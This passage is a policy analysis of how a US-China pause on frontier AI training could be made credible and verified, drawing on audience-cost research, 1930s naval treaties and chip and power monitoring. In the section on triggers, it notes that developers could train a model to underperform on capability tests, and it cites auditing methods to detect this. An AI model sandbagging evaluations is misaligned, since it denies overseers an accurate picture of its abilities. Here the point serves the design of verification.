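Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 was "extremely costly". They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat.

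| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Hand-tying | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more believable only when X could recover the money by keeping its word. Other low costs didn't help, perhaps because accepting only a small cost suggests that the sender is unwilling to accept a larger one. Even a high instalment cost did not make the threat significantly more believable than making it for free.

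The comparison between rows is less reliable because wording had a large effect. The free threats differed only in wording, yet their average scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. At high cost, deposits and hand-tying scored almost the same.

### How audience costs are supposed to work

An audience cost is the political penalty a leader pays at home for going back on a public commitment. It is the easiest form of hand-tying to arrange, since it takes only a speech. For a pause pledge, the theory runs as follows:

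1. The US president publicly promises to halt training if China does.
2. If China halts and American training continues, voters find out.
3. Enough of them object to the broken promise, even if they like the policy.
4. They can punish the president for it, at the polls or through Congress.
5. The president foresees this and keeps the promise.
6. Chinese leaders understand all of this, so they believe the promise from the start.

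If any of these steps fails, breaking the promise carries little penalty. The fourth step is already doubtful in Trump's case because the Constitution bars him from another term, although his party will still face voters.

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) used survey experiments to test whether voters object to inconsistency. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the US president had said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president had threatened to send troops but didn't send them. The president sent no troops in either story, so the difference in approval measured the penalty for the empty threat.

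The penalty was 16 percentage points, and 72% of respondents said they disapproved because the president had said one thing and done another. Tomz varied the invader's power, motive and type of government, as well as the American interests at stake, and found a penalty across a wide range of conditions.

But people who disliked the threat itself would also have rated that president lower. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, designed an experiment to separate disapproval of the threat from disapproval of the inconsistency. They concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the penalty varies considerably with the leader's constituency. A promise to pause would divide voters in a similar way, because some Americans would dislike the promise from the start and be pleased if it were broken.

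Voters may also care more about competence than national honour. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes a study in which people judged leaders more by how competent they seemed than by how well they protected the country's reputation. If so, voters might see a president who secretly kept training and came out ahead as shrewd.

### Doubts from history

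Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They give four reasons:

- Leaders rarely make threats clear enough to trap themselves.
- Voters care more about the policy than about whether it matches what the leader said.
- Voters who care about national honour do so whether or not the leader has made a threat.
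- Authoritarian governments on the receiving end don't reason about democratic voters in the way the theory requires.

They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for an empty threat. Their clearest example of an ultimatum is the Suez crisis of 1956, which they classify as a case where a democracy backed down and its public did not punish the leader. They also doubt that surveys reflect politics, because a survey draws people's attention to the broken threat, while news coverage may not.

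The historian Marc Trachtenberg came to a similar view in 2012. After studying a dozen great-power crises, he found it hard to identify any in which audience costs "played much of a role at all" (quoted in Quek). In *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (2012), Slantchev replied that Trachtenberg had ignored later versions of the theory and that the evidence in many of the cases was unpersuasive.

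Defenders also point out that leaders who fear audience costs avoid threats they might have to abandon, so historians will seldom see a leader punished for backing down. Snyder and Borghard accept that this complicates the evidence, but answer that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and historians can observe what happens next.

*Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* (2026), a survey experiment with 1,404 Americans, found that people in a threatened country recognise that a foreign leader who backs down suffers politically at home. But ordinary Americans are a poor stand-in for the Chinese leadership, so this only partly answers Snyder and Borghard.

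### Promises of restraint

Most of this research concerns threats to fight, but *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) also tested a promise not to fight. Its 2,226 participants read a story like the one Tomz used, but in some versions the president promised to stay out of the war and then sent troops anyway. Approval of that president was 41%, compared with 53% for one who threatened to send troops and did. Breaking the promise therefore lowered approval by 12 points, while an empty threat lowered it by 22.

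The 12-point gap in approval almost disappeared when the president cited new information and military experts agreed. Approval then rose to 51%, which was not significantly different from the 53% for the consistent president.

A conditional pause pledge comes with an excuse of this kind. A president who wanted to resume training could announce new intelligence that China had cheated, and the promise would no longer apply if that were true. Voters probably couldn't tell if the intelligence were wrong or invented, because the evidence would be secret. The promise in the experiment had no such condition, so the result may overstate the penalty for breaking a pause pledge.

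Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Secrecy makes punishment even less likely. Everyone can see when a president fails to send promised troops, but a government can hide that it has broken a pause.

Vagueness also weakens the penalty for breaking a pledge. Snyder and Borghard observe that leaders who leave loopholes can usually back down without embarrassment. The pause offers of 2026 have many loopholes, including Anthropic's "expects" and Amodei's "we", so an audience would have to agree on what Anthropic or Amodei had promised before it could hold either to it.

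A country that breaks its pledge could still damage its reputation abroad. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* describes a US survey experiment about hypothetical military build-ups by China and Japan. Breaking a commitment to peace made a country's later commitments less credible, especially if the country was a rival. This gives Beijing some reason to keep a promise to Washington if it expects to need American trust again. Beijing would have much less reason if it thought breaking the promise would give it lasting dominance, because other states would then have few ways to retaliate.

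### Whether China's leaders can tie their hands

China has no competitive national elections, but its leaders could still face audience costs. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that in many autocracies the audience is the elite, such as senior party officials and generals. These elites can hold a leader to a commitment if they can act together to remove the leader, and foreigners will believe the commitment if they can see that the elites have this power. A dictator who controls appointments and the security services has no such audience.

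On this account, China's leaders could bind themselves to a promise more easily when they shared power than they can under Xi, who has abolished the limit on presidential terms and filled the Communist Party's top body with allies. US officials would struggle to name anyone in Beijing who could punish him for breaking a pause.

Jessica Chen Weiss, who studies Chinese foreign policy, argued in a 2013 article that Beijing can show resolve by allowing nationalist protests. These are risky because they can turn against the government and become harder to stop as they grow. Beijing allowed them in 1999, after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade. It held them back in 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. This restraint suggested that it wanted to settle the matter.

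Nationalist protest is poorly suited to holding Beijing to a pause. It makes it politically harder for Beijing to give way to the United States, and a state newspaper had already called Amodei's September plan a "Cold War playbook". Protesters might object if Beijing agreed to stop, but they would be unlikely to protest because it had secretly continued. Beijing could show goodwill by restraining nationalist anger, as it did in 2001, which would make a pause easier to start but wouldn't penalise Beijing for ending it.

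In survey experiments published in 2019, Weiss and Allan Dafoe found that Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force, and approved more of restraint when officials justified it as a route to future success. A government could use the same justification for a pause, or for abandoning one.

*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates audience costs country by country and finds that they depend not only on whether a country is a democracy, but also on press freedom, the rules for appointing and removing leaders, and historical rivalries. China has a long rivalry with the United States but no free press to report a secret training run. A pledge from Beijing would therefore need backing other than domestic opinion, and American opinion may not be much more dependable.

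### Devices that could bind a pledger

Governments and companies could arrange penalties or obstacles in advance. The table compares five devices by who could undo them and how fast.

| Device | Who could undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| A statute that halts training once an official certifies a condition | Congress and the president, by repeal; the official, by changing the certification; the president, by not enforcing the law | Usually months for repeal; a day for the other two |
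| Money or chips held by a third party | The third party, or anyone able to pressure or rob it | Minutes to days, once the third party gives way |
| A published contract | The parties, if they all agree | A day |
| Outside monitors with a right to publish | The company or government that admits them | Hours, though expelling them would raise an alarm |
| Capacity visibly left idle | Its owner | Hours or days if the chips are still installed; longer if the owner has dismantled them |

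Congress could pass a statute requiring developers to stop large training runs once a named official certified that China had stopped. It attached conditions to nuclear testing in a 1992 law. An AI statute would bind companies that had never made a pledge, and it would largely remove the antitrust problem.

The certifying official would be the weak point. If that official answered to the president, a president who no longer wanted a pause could have the official withhold the certificate. Congress could reverse the default, so that a pause continued unless the official certified that China had resumed training. The president would then need someone to sign a false statement, which is harder than getting an official to withhold a certificate.

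A president could also reinterpret the law. Patell and Guest cite the 2011 air strikes on Libya, when the US government argued that a 60-day legal limit did not apply because the strikes did not amount to "hostilities". Lawyers could argue similarly about what counts as "training". Or the president could decline to enforce the law, as Trump did in January 2025, when he suspended enforcement of a ban on TikTok the day after it took effect. In China, the Party leadership controls both the legislature and the courts, so a statute would bind companies and junior officials but not the people who made the pledge.

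**Money or chips held by a third party** can deter cheating even if voters don't care about the promise, but the deposit has to be large. If a company expects to gain $20 billion by secretly training through a pause and sees a one-in-four chance of losing its deposit, only a deposit above $80 billion would deter it. Even the largest sum a country could afford might not deter it if it expected AI to transform its economy. Patell and Guest suggest, speculatively, depositing things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

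They consider chips more promising than money. The United States could house many chips in a country it had little control over and keep using them remotely. If it broke its pledge, the host could seize or destroy them. Chips would also become more valuable as AI did, so they would lose less of their deterrent effect over time than money would.

Patell and Guest worry that a state could behave well until it got its deposit back and then attack. A temporary pause mostly avoids this problem, because the third party would return the deposit when the pause ended and the pledger was free to resume anyway. The chips could still be stolen, though theft would be harder if the host could destroy them quickly. The two governments would also have to find a host they both trusted, and the US government would have to let it hold advanced chips.

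A company could sign and publish a contract to pay damages if it trained during a pause. This is stronger than a policy on its own website, which it can rewrite alone. But the other party can waive its rights, so the company would need a partner that cared more about the pause than about the company's goodwill. A competitor might qualify, but contracting with one would bring back the antitrust risk.

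A non-profit group might be a safer partner, though it would have trouble proving how much a broken pledge had harmed it. American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty out of proportion to the harm, and a lawsuit could outlast the pause. If the pledge is between governments, no court could reliably make the United States or China pay.

Outside monitors help mainly by telling an audience when a pledger has broken its promise, since nobody can penalize a breach they don't know about. Monitors need the right to publish as much as they need access, because a clean report proves little if a company or government can veto their findings. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised independent evaluators employee-like access, but a government would be much slower to admit foreigners to a secret project. CSET notes that costly signals in AI involve tensions between transparency, privacy and security.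 A monitor who knows enough to confirm that training has stopped may also know enough to help a competitor.

Leaving a data centre switched off costs its owner money every month. If $10 billion of chips last five years, each idle year wastes about $2 billion. A cheat would mind this more than an ordinary fee, because it wants to use the chips. But the owner can stop paying at any time by switching them back on. Quek notes that instalment costs of this kind may need to be backed by hand-tying. A large stock of idle chips also makes breaking the pause more rewarding, because the owner can resume at full speed. Removing the chips would delay that, but it would also slow an honest restart.

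Combining measures could fill some of these gaps. Monitors could check whether a data centre was idle, and a contract could instruct a third party to keep the pledger's deposit if the monitors published a finding that it was not. The pledger would no longer be the only judge of its own conduct. Patell and Guest expect any single measure to fall short, but think several together might reassure an initially uncertain adversary.

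## What the rival must do to start or end the pause

Monitors can report a broken pledge only if the pledge defines what counts as breaking it. "If China pauses" is too vague to do that. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) summarizes Amodei's December condition as a verifiable global freeze that includes China. That condition also leaves open whose conduct counts and who decides whether it is enough.

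### Writing the trigger

"China" could mean the Chinese state, a list of companies or every developer above a certain size. A list is easy to check but soon goes out of date, and a military laboratory or new start-up that isn't on it could carry on without breaking the pause. A size limit also covers newcomers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence until it is safe. The treaty would cover any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each government would be responsible for everyone in its jurisdiction, including a company that hired someone in a second country to operate chips in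 a third.

A "pause" could cover large training runs, automated AI research, model releases or chip purchases. A rival that halted only releases or purchases could keep building better models in private, so the trigger should cover training or automated research, although both are easier to hide than releases or purchases.

Sometimes the condition depends only on whether the rival signs an agreement, which can be checked without inspections. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, which the United States, Britain and France signed in London in 1936, limited battleship guns to a calibre of 14 inches. The limit would rise to 16 inches if any signatory of an earlier naval treaty had not agreed to 14 by 1 April 1937. Japan, one of those signatories, did not agree, so the limit rose.

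A signature can't show that a government is keeping its word, and neither can a law that its leaders can change or ignore. A pledge could use signatures to set a starting date and then rely on observed conduct.

Whether the pledge works can depend on who certifies the rival's conduct. Under MIRI's draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing any training run above 10²² FLOP, so either country can stop a run it distrusts. Requiring both to agree works badly for accusations, because the treaty's executive council would start with only the United States and China as members and could order an inspection of a suspected site only by consensus. Each country could therefore block an inspection of itself. It could apparently also block a finding that it had broken the treaty, although another article lets a government act alone on "credible evidence".

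If each government decides for itself whether the other has broken the pause, neither can veto the finding, but either can easily invent a violation. A panel with a neutral member avoids both problems if the two governments can find someone they both trust.

### Compute, capability tests and AI's share of research

A drafter who wants to limit development itself has three main measures to choose from.

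| Measure | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large runs, before the model exists | Better methods that need less compute | Train several models below the limit and merge them |
| Capability tests | Dangerous skills, however the model got them | Dangers nobody thought to test for | Make the model underperform on the test |
| AI's share of AI research | The feedback loop behind recursive self-improvement | Large runs that people plan and carry out | Describe AI research as ordinary programming |

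Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which AI models need stricter rules. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold at 10²⁶. Developers of models above either threshold have extra duties, but neither law requires them to stop.

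MIRI's draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small group with unmonitored chips could train a minor model but would struggle to train a banned one.

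Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Compute can serve as a substitute because inspectors can measure it in advance. It becomes less accurate over time, since the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. If a pledge fixed its limit at 10²⁵ FLOP for three years, developers could by the end train a model within that limit that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods.

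*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping compute as the trigger and using capability tests to adjust it. Regulators could lower the limit whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. That is easier within one jurisdiction than between rivals. EU officials can update their threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament, but the United States and China would have to agree on every change. MIRI's compromise would let the head of the treaty's technical body change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

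Capability tests alone make a poor trigger, partly because someone has to train the dangerous model before anyone can test it. Testers also need access to the model, which a rival is unlikely to give them before release. Developers might deliberately train a model to do badly on the tests. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, suggests auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and by having AI search the company's research for signs of deception. Both methods require the company to give the auditors access.

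AI's share of research comes closest to measuring what worries people about recursive self-improvement, but it can be misleading. Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time and AI does 80% of the coding instantly. Claude was writing roughly that share of Anthropic's code in May 2026. The total time falls by 40%, so research goes about 1.7 times as fast. That gain is large but much smaller than people might expect from "80%", and a different company could gain more from a smaller share.

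AI Futures Project has a simpler version of this trigger. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would check a date instead of estimating a percentage, though they would still have to decide which tasks counted as AI research.

AI Futures Project also proposes limiting how companies divide their compute. To pause completely, they would use all of it to serve customers. To slow down, they would use at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that they mostly publish, leaving 5% for improving their models. A company could get around this by generating training data before the rule began, or by paying an outside firm to generate it. AI Futures Project would ban buying data this way, but thinks stockpiling it beforehand is one of the biggest weaknesses of a complete pause.

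Compute is probably still the best main trigger for a pledge between rivals, provided they revise the limit regularly.

### Ways out

The simplest way to end a pause is to set a fixed term, because both sides know in advance when it expires. But that also lets them stockpile chips and data, then resume at full speed. If the pause lapses unless both sides renew it, either can end it by doing nothing. If it continues until both agree to end it, a side that likes its position can keep the other from resuming.

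Ending the pause at a safety milestone ties its end to the reason for pausing. MIRI suggests conditions such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. These suit MIRI's plan for a pause that could last decades, but nobody could build a years-long record in the year or two that Amodei has discussed. A shorter pause would need a narrower milestone and someone other than the developers to judge whether they had met it.

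A breakthrough in a third country could make the pause pointless for both sides. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States and China alone stopped, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Many arms treaties also let a country withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice. MIRI's draft requires 12 months, during which the departing country would have to give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters. The drafters acknowledge that this goes beyond the precedents they readily found.

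The right notice period is hard to choose. If the length of task that models can handle keeps doubling every four months, it would grow eightfold during a 12-month notice period. A government that believed its rival was cheating would not wait that long, and one that planned to cheat would not give notice. With a 90-day period, more governments might comply, but the other side would have less time to respond.

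### Matching a violation instead of ending the pause

If any violation ends the pause completely, a government that discovers a small one must either ignore it or go back to racing. The escalator clause in the 1936 naval treaty offered an option between these two. The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons, but if a country outside the treaty built or authorised a larger one, members could exceed the limit as far as they thought their security required. Before doing so, a member had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why, consult them about keeping the increase small, and wait three months.

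Japan had walked out of the negotiations, and by early 1938 there were persistent reports that it was building larger battleships. Britain, France and the United States asked Japan about the reports, but it refused to answer. In a telegram to London on 8 March, the US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull (1938), admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of such a ship, but he thought the refusal itself affected American security. A few days later he proposed a note saying that Japan's silence left the members "no alternative" but to accept the reports.

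Britain made the same argument when it invoked the clause, according to *NAVAL FORCE*, an April 1938 New Zealand newspaper report on Papers Past. Japanese naval circles replied that a country with a weaker navy needed to keep its plans secret. An innocent country could plausibly refuse to disclose its plans for that reason, and China could say the same about its AI laboratories.

The Times hoped the three-month wait might still make larger ships unnecessary (*NAVAL EXPANSION*, Papers Past). But in July a British minister told Parliament that Japan had offered no information or assurances during the talks either (Hansard, 1938).

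The members kept limits on their battleships. Hull had wanted no upper limit on size, while the British wanted a low one. On 30 June the United States, Britain and France settled on 45,000 tons and kept the 16-inch limit on guns. Hansard records that Britain planned to stay at 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped other European navies would too. The French foreign minister, Paul-Boncour, had already promised that France would keep to the old limits as long as no other power in continental Europe exceeded them. Germany signed a similar agreement with Britain the same day, and Italy joined the new protocol in December.

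The suspicions were correct, as Japan had begun building the battleship Yamato in November 1937, a ship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. If the clause had required proof, the other navies would have remained at 35,000 tons. But because they did not know what Japan was building, their new limit was still far too low to match it. The clause preserved some restraint among the countries that already accepted limits, but it did not restrain Japan.

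Permission to match a rival in one kind of weapon can also lead a country to keep more of another kind. An earlier treaty, from 1930, also had an escalator clause, which Britain used to keep extra destroyers. That entitled Japan to keep more destroyers too, but Japan wanted to use part of the allowance for submarines. When the United States objected, Japan invoked the clause on its own behalf to keep 15,000 tons of old submarines (Papers Past's *NAVAL FREEDOM*).

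AI Futures Project suggests a similar adjustment for AI. The United States would set a maximum level of risk for its companies, tighten it if China brought in similar rules and relax it if China sped up. This would avoid an abrupt return to full speed, but the adjustments would have to come much faster than in 1938. A battleship took years to build, so a three-month wait made little difference, whereas an AI developer can finish a large training run in that time.

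### A sample clause and three cases

Suppose the United States and China agreed to the following terms, with numbers chosen only for illustration.

1. Each government stops every developer under its control, at home or abroad, from using more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, or more than 10²⁴ to train an existing model further.
2. The pause starts 30 days after both governments sign, provided a panel certifies that neither side has such a run under way. Each government appoints one member, and those two choose a third from another country. The panel decides by majority.
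3. The pause lasts 12 months, and continues after that only if both governments renew it.
4. A government that suspects a violation can demand an explanation within five days and an inspection within ten. The panel then decides whether there was a violation.
5. If there was, the other side may train one model with as much compute as the violator used. It may resume fully if the violation continues for another 30 days. If a government refuses an inspection, the other side may use up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP per model until inspectors get in.
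6. If a developer in a third country exceeds the limit, the two governments consult for 30 days. If they cannot stop it, both may train up to the level it reached.

If a Chinese company released a model two months into the pause that outperformed every American one, and anyone could download it, the release would not in itself violate the clause, which limits compute rather than capability or releases. Many Americans would still call it cheating, but the company might have trained the model before the pause or used a more efficient method. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model when it came out, took only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, well within the limit. If the panel found nothing wrong in the training records, the United States would have to stay paused while visibly behind.

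American companies could download and study the model, so China would gain less from it than from a secret one. But the clause lacks a procedure for lowering the limit. Under the adjustment that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, the panel could lower the limit for both countries if the new model did with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP what had previously taken 10²⁵.

Suppose American intelligence suspects a secret training run at a data centre that Beijing says is used for weather forecasting, and Beijing refuses an inspection. Say the Americans already thought a violation was 20% likely, and that a guilty government would refuse 90% of the time and an innocent one 30%, perhaps to protect military secrets. The refusal raises the probability of a violation to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%, which is too high to ignore but isn't proof.

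Under the fifth term, the United States could triple its limit while the rest of the pause stayed in force. China could reverse the increase by admitting inspectors if it were innocent. But if it were training a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, the American response would be far too small, as the new battleship limit was in 1938. The United States could also gain by making accusations about sites it knows China will never open. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 such inspections in any country each year. A similar cap would help here, although a single refusal would still be enough to raise the limit.

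In the last case, a company in a third country trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither the United States nor China has broken its promise. If they failed to stop the company within 30 days, both could train up to the same level, which would double the limit without removing it. They might not need to, because a company can exceed the limit and still be well behind the frontier. The United States could follow the French example of 1938 and stay at the old limit as long as China did.

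The sixth term also gives both governments a reason to arrange the violation themselves. An American or Chinese company could pay a foreign one to exceed the limit, then take advantage of the higher limit that follows. The first term might not cover this, because "under its control" doesn't clearly include a customer or an investor. A better version would make each government responsible for any run that its companies pay for or supply with chips.

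Under MIRI's draft, members would try to stop the third company instead of matching it. They would refuse it chips, then consider sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on its data centres. A promise between two countries to pause would then commit them to stopping everyone else, which goes much further than any of the 2026 offers.

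## Checking that the rival has stopped

The sample clause assumes that each government can find out what the other's developers are doing. Inspectors would have to check that known data centres were not running banned training, and that there were no secret ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that they concentrate on known sites. Secret sites are the harder problem, because they become easier to hide as models need less compute.

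### Five ways of checking

Governments could combine five methods. The delays below are rough estimates, since nobody has tried these methods against a real AI pause.

| Method | What it can detect | How soon | What it exposes | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Undeclared data centres | During construction, or months after they start up | Electricity use of ordinary businesses | Yes for large sites; for small ones, the evidence comes from other hidden loads, such as cannabis farms |
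| Chip counts and sales records | Missing chips | At sale or at the next count | Customers and order sizes | Partly: researchers have traced most chips to an owner, but far fewer to a building |
| Monitoring what chips compute | Training on chips declared for other work | Hours or days | Little if the system works as designed; otherwise models and data | Researchers have tested some parts; whole systems are still pilots |
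| Auditors inside companies | Banned projects at known companies | Days or weeks | Almost everything | In use at Anthropic and starting at OpenAI, to check safety; between rival states, the case rests on argument |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Any project that enough people know about | Unpredictable | Possibly the source's identity | Governments rely on both already, but their success against secret AI projects is a matter of judgement |

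### Looking for secret data centres

Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, because the cooling equipment makes them recognisable. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI used satellite images, permits and company documents to locate sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites.

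Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates that 16 H100s draw 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American households. Sixteen is about the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered. The chips also draw this power around the clock, whereas most businesses use much less at night. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only six used power that steadily.

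The best real test of using electricity data to find hidden sites involved cannabis growers in British Columbia. By the early 2010s, they were stealing electricity at up to about 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much as a 16-chip cluster. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering parts of its network with the power customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. But BC Hydro ran its own network, while American inspectors would need accurate data from Chinese utilities, which a government with a secret project could alter.

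A cheat could also put its chips behind the meter of a factory that already uses a lot of power. Finding them would take physical inspections, about 30,000 a year in many of Parshall's scenarios, which is about as many as the United States carries out for workplace safety. Fewer sites could hide a large training run. Using 10²⁷ FLOP in two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW, and only about 50 American industrial sites draw that much power. Parshall leaves out power generated off the grid, which a state could use.

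A state might also hide chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could run chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s there, but only under demanding conditions. Ordinary industrial buildings would be easier to use, and building them would attract less attention.

Counting chips would reduce the need to search for data centres. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to a registered data centre. They would also need Chinese records to count chips made in China.

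The chips already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. If 1% of those 3.36 million chips were in secret data centres and as powerful as H100s, they would be more than enough for Parshall's large run.

Inspectors could also check where a registered chip is by timing its replies to trusted servers, since the delay limits how far the chip can be from each server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this as possible with existing technology, although nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

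Human sources may reveal activity that satellites miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible within a year. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would each gather their own intelligence and promise not to interfere with the other's satellites. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, don't expect satellites to be enough, so they also include protected channels for whistleblowers.

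A secret project is more likely to be exposed if more people know about it. If each person independently had a 1% chance of exposing it in a year, a project known to 500 people would have a 99% chance of being exposed that year, while one known to 20 people would have an 18% chance. The real chance per person could be much lower in China, where a whistleblower would risk severe punishment.

### Watching what the chips compute

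A declared data centre can serve customers one day and train a new model the next, so inspectors would want to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). Training has a distinctive pattern of power use, which Parshall found could be recognised from outside the building. Some checks need no new technology. For example, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a company claiming to spend $1 billion of compute on weather simulations could look suspicious.

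A stricter check is recomputation. The data centre records what its chips did, and inspectors rerun a random sample elsewhere to see whether the results match. AI chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so inspectors have had to accept approximate matches, and a cheat could hide other work within that margin.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced inference results exactly, given enough information about the original software and hardware. This worked even on a different type of Nvidia chip, and it didn't slow the original work. The method helps to confirm that chips are doing what their owner says. But the tests covered only inference, so they don't show that inspectors could check a large training run. They also don't show that inspectors could find undeclared chips.

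### Auditors now or new hardware first

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Choussat and Khoja argue that governments don't need to wait for better technology. They propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the other country's leading AI companies. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of chip activity. Companies already keep most of these records for their own use, and AI agents could help the inspectors search them.

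This would allow checks on rules that satellites can't monitor, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research without supervision. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of enforcing such rules and ranks them by informal assessment. To find projects outside the known companies, Choussat and Khoja would compare chip producers' sales records with declared compute, and use satellites and power data as a further precaution.

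The opposing view is that neither government would give a rival that much access, so both governments first need hardware that can prove a claim without revealing anything else. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples, such as proving that certain chips are doing only inference or that a training run follows agreed code, without showing inspectors the model or customers' data. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm with a commercial interest in this approach, is building a pilot system on Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is running another test on H100s, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

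An AI Frontiers article responds that states can already steal trade secrets easily, so inspection would reveal little more. This is the weakest part of its case. If China could easily take everything, its developers would have less reason to copy American models by distillation, as US agencies accuse them of doing. The article also cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's nuclear warheads for more than two decades. But reading a laboratory's code could teach a rival how to build its next model, whereas counting warheads doesn't teach inspectors how to make them.

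Auditors could probably check known companies well enough for a short slowdown if both governments accepted the loss of secrecy. The new hardware matters mainly because it could make inspections acceptable to those governments. It is not ready, and Al Ramiah and colleagues admitted as much in 2025 about chips modified to enforce limits on training. Neither audits nor hardware would solve the problem of secret sites.

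### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI let in embedded evaluators in late 2026, which was a first, limited trial of auditing. Amodei called these evaluators the key step toward making pacing commitments verifiable and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR staff received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require it to remove certain sensitive information.

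METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but the report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to explain whether its findings depended on the missing material. A rival checking a pause would want information about compute and training, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish.

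OpenAI's evaluators have less access. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week visit:

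- Staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.
- OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information.
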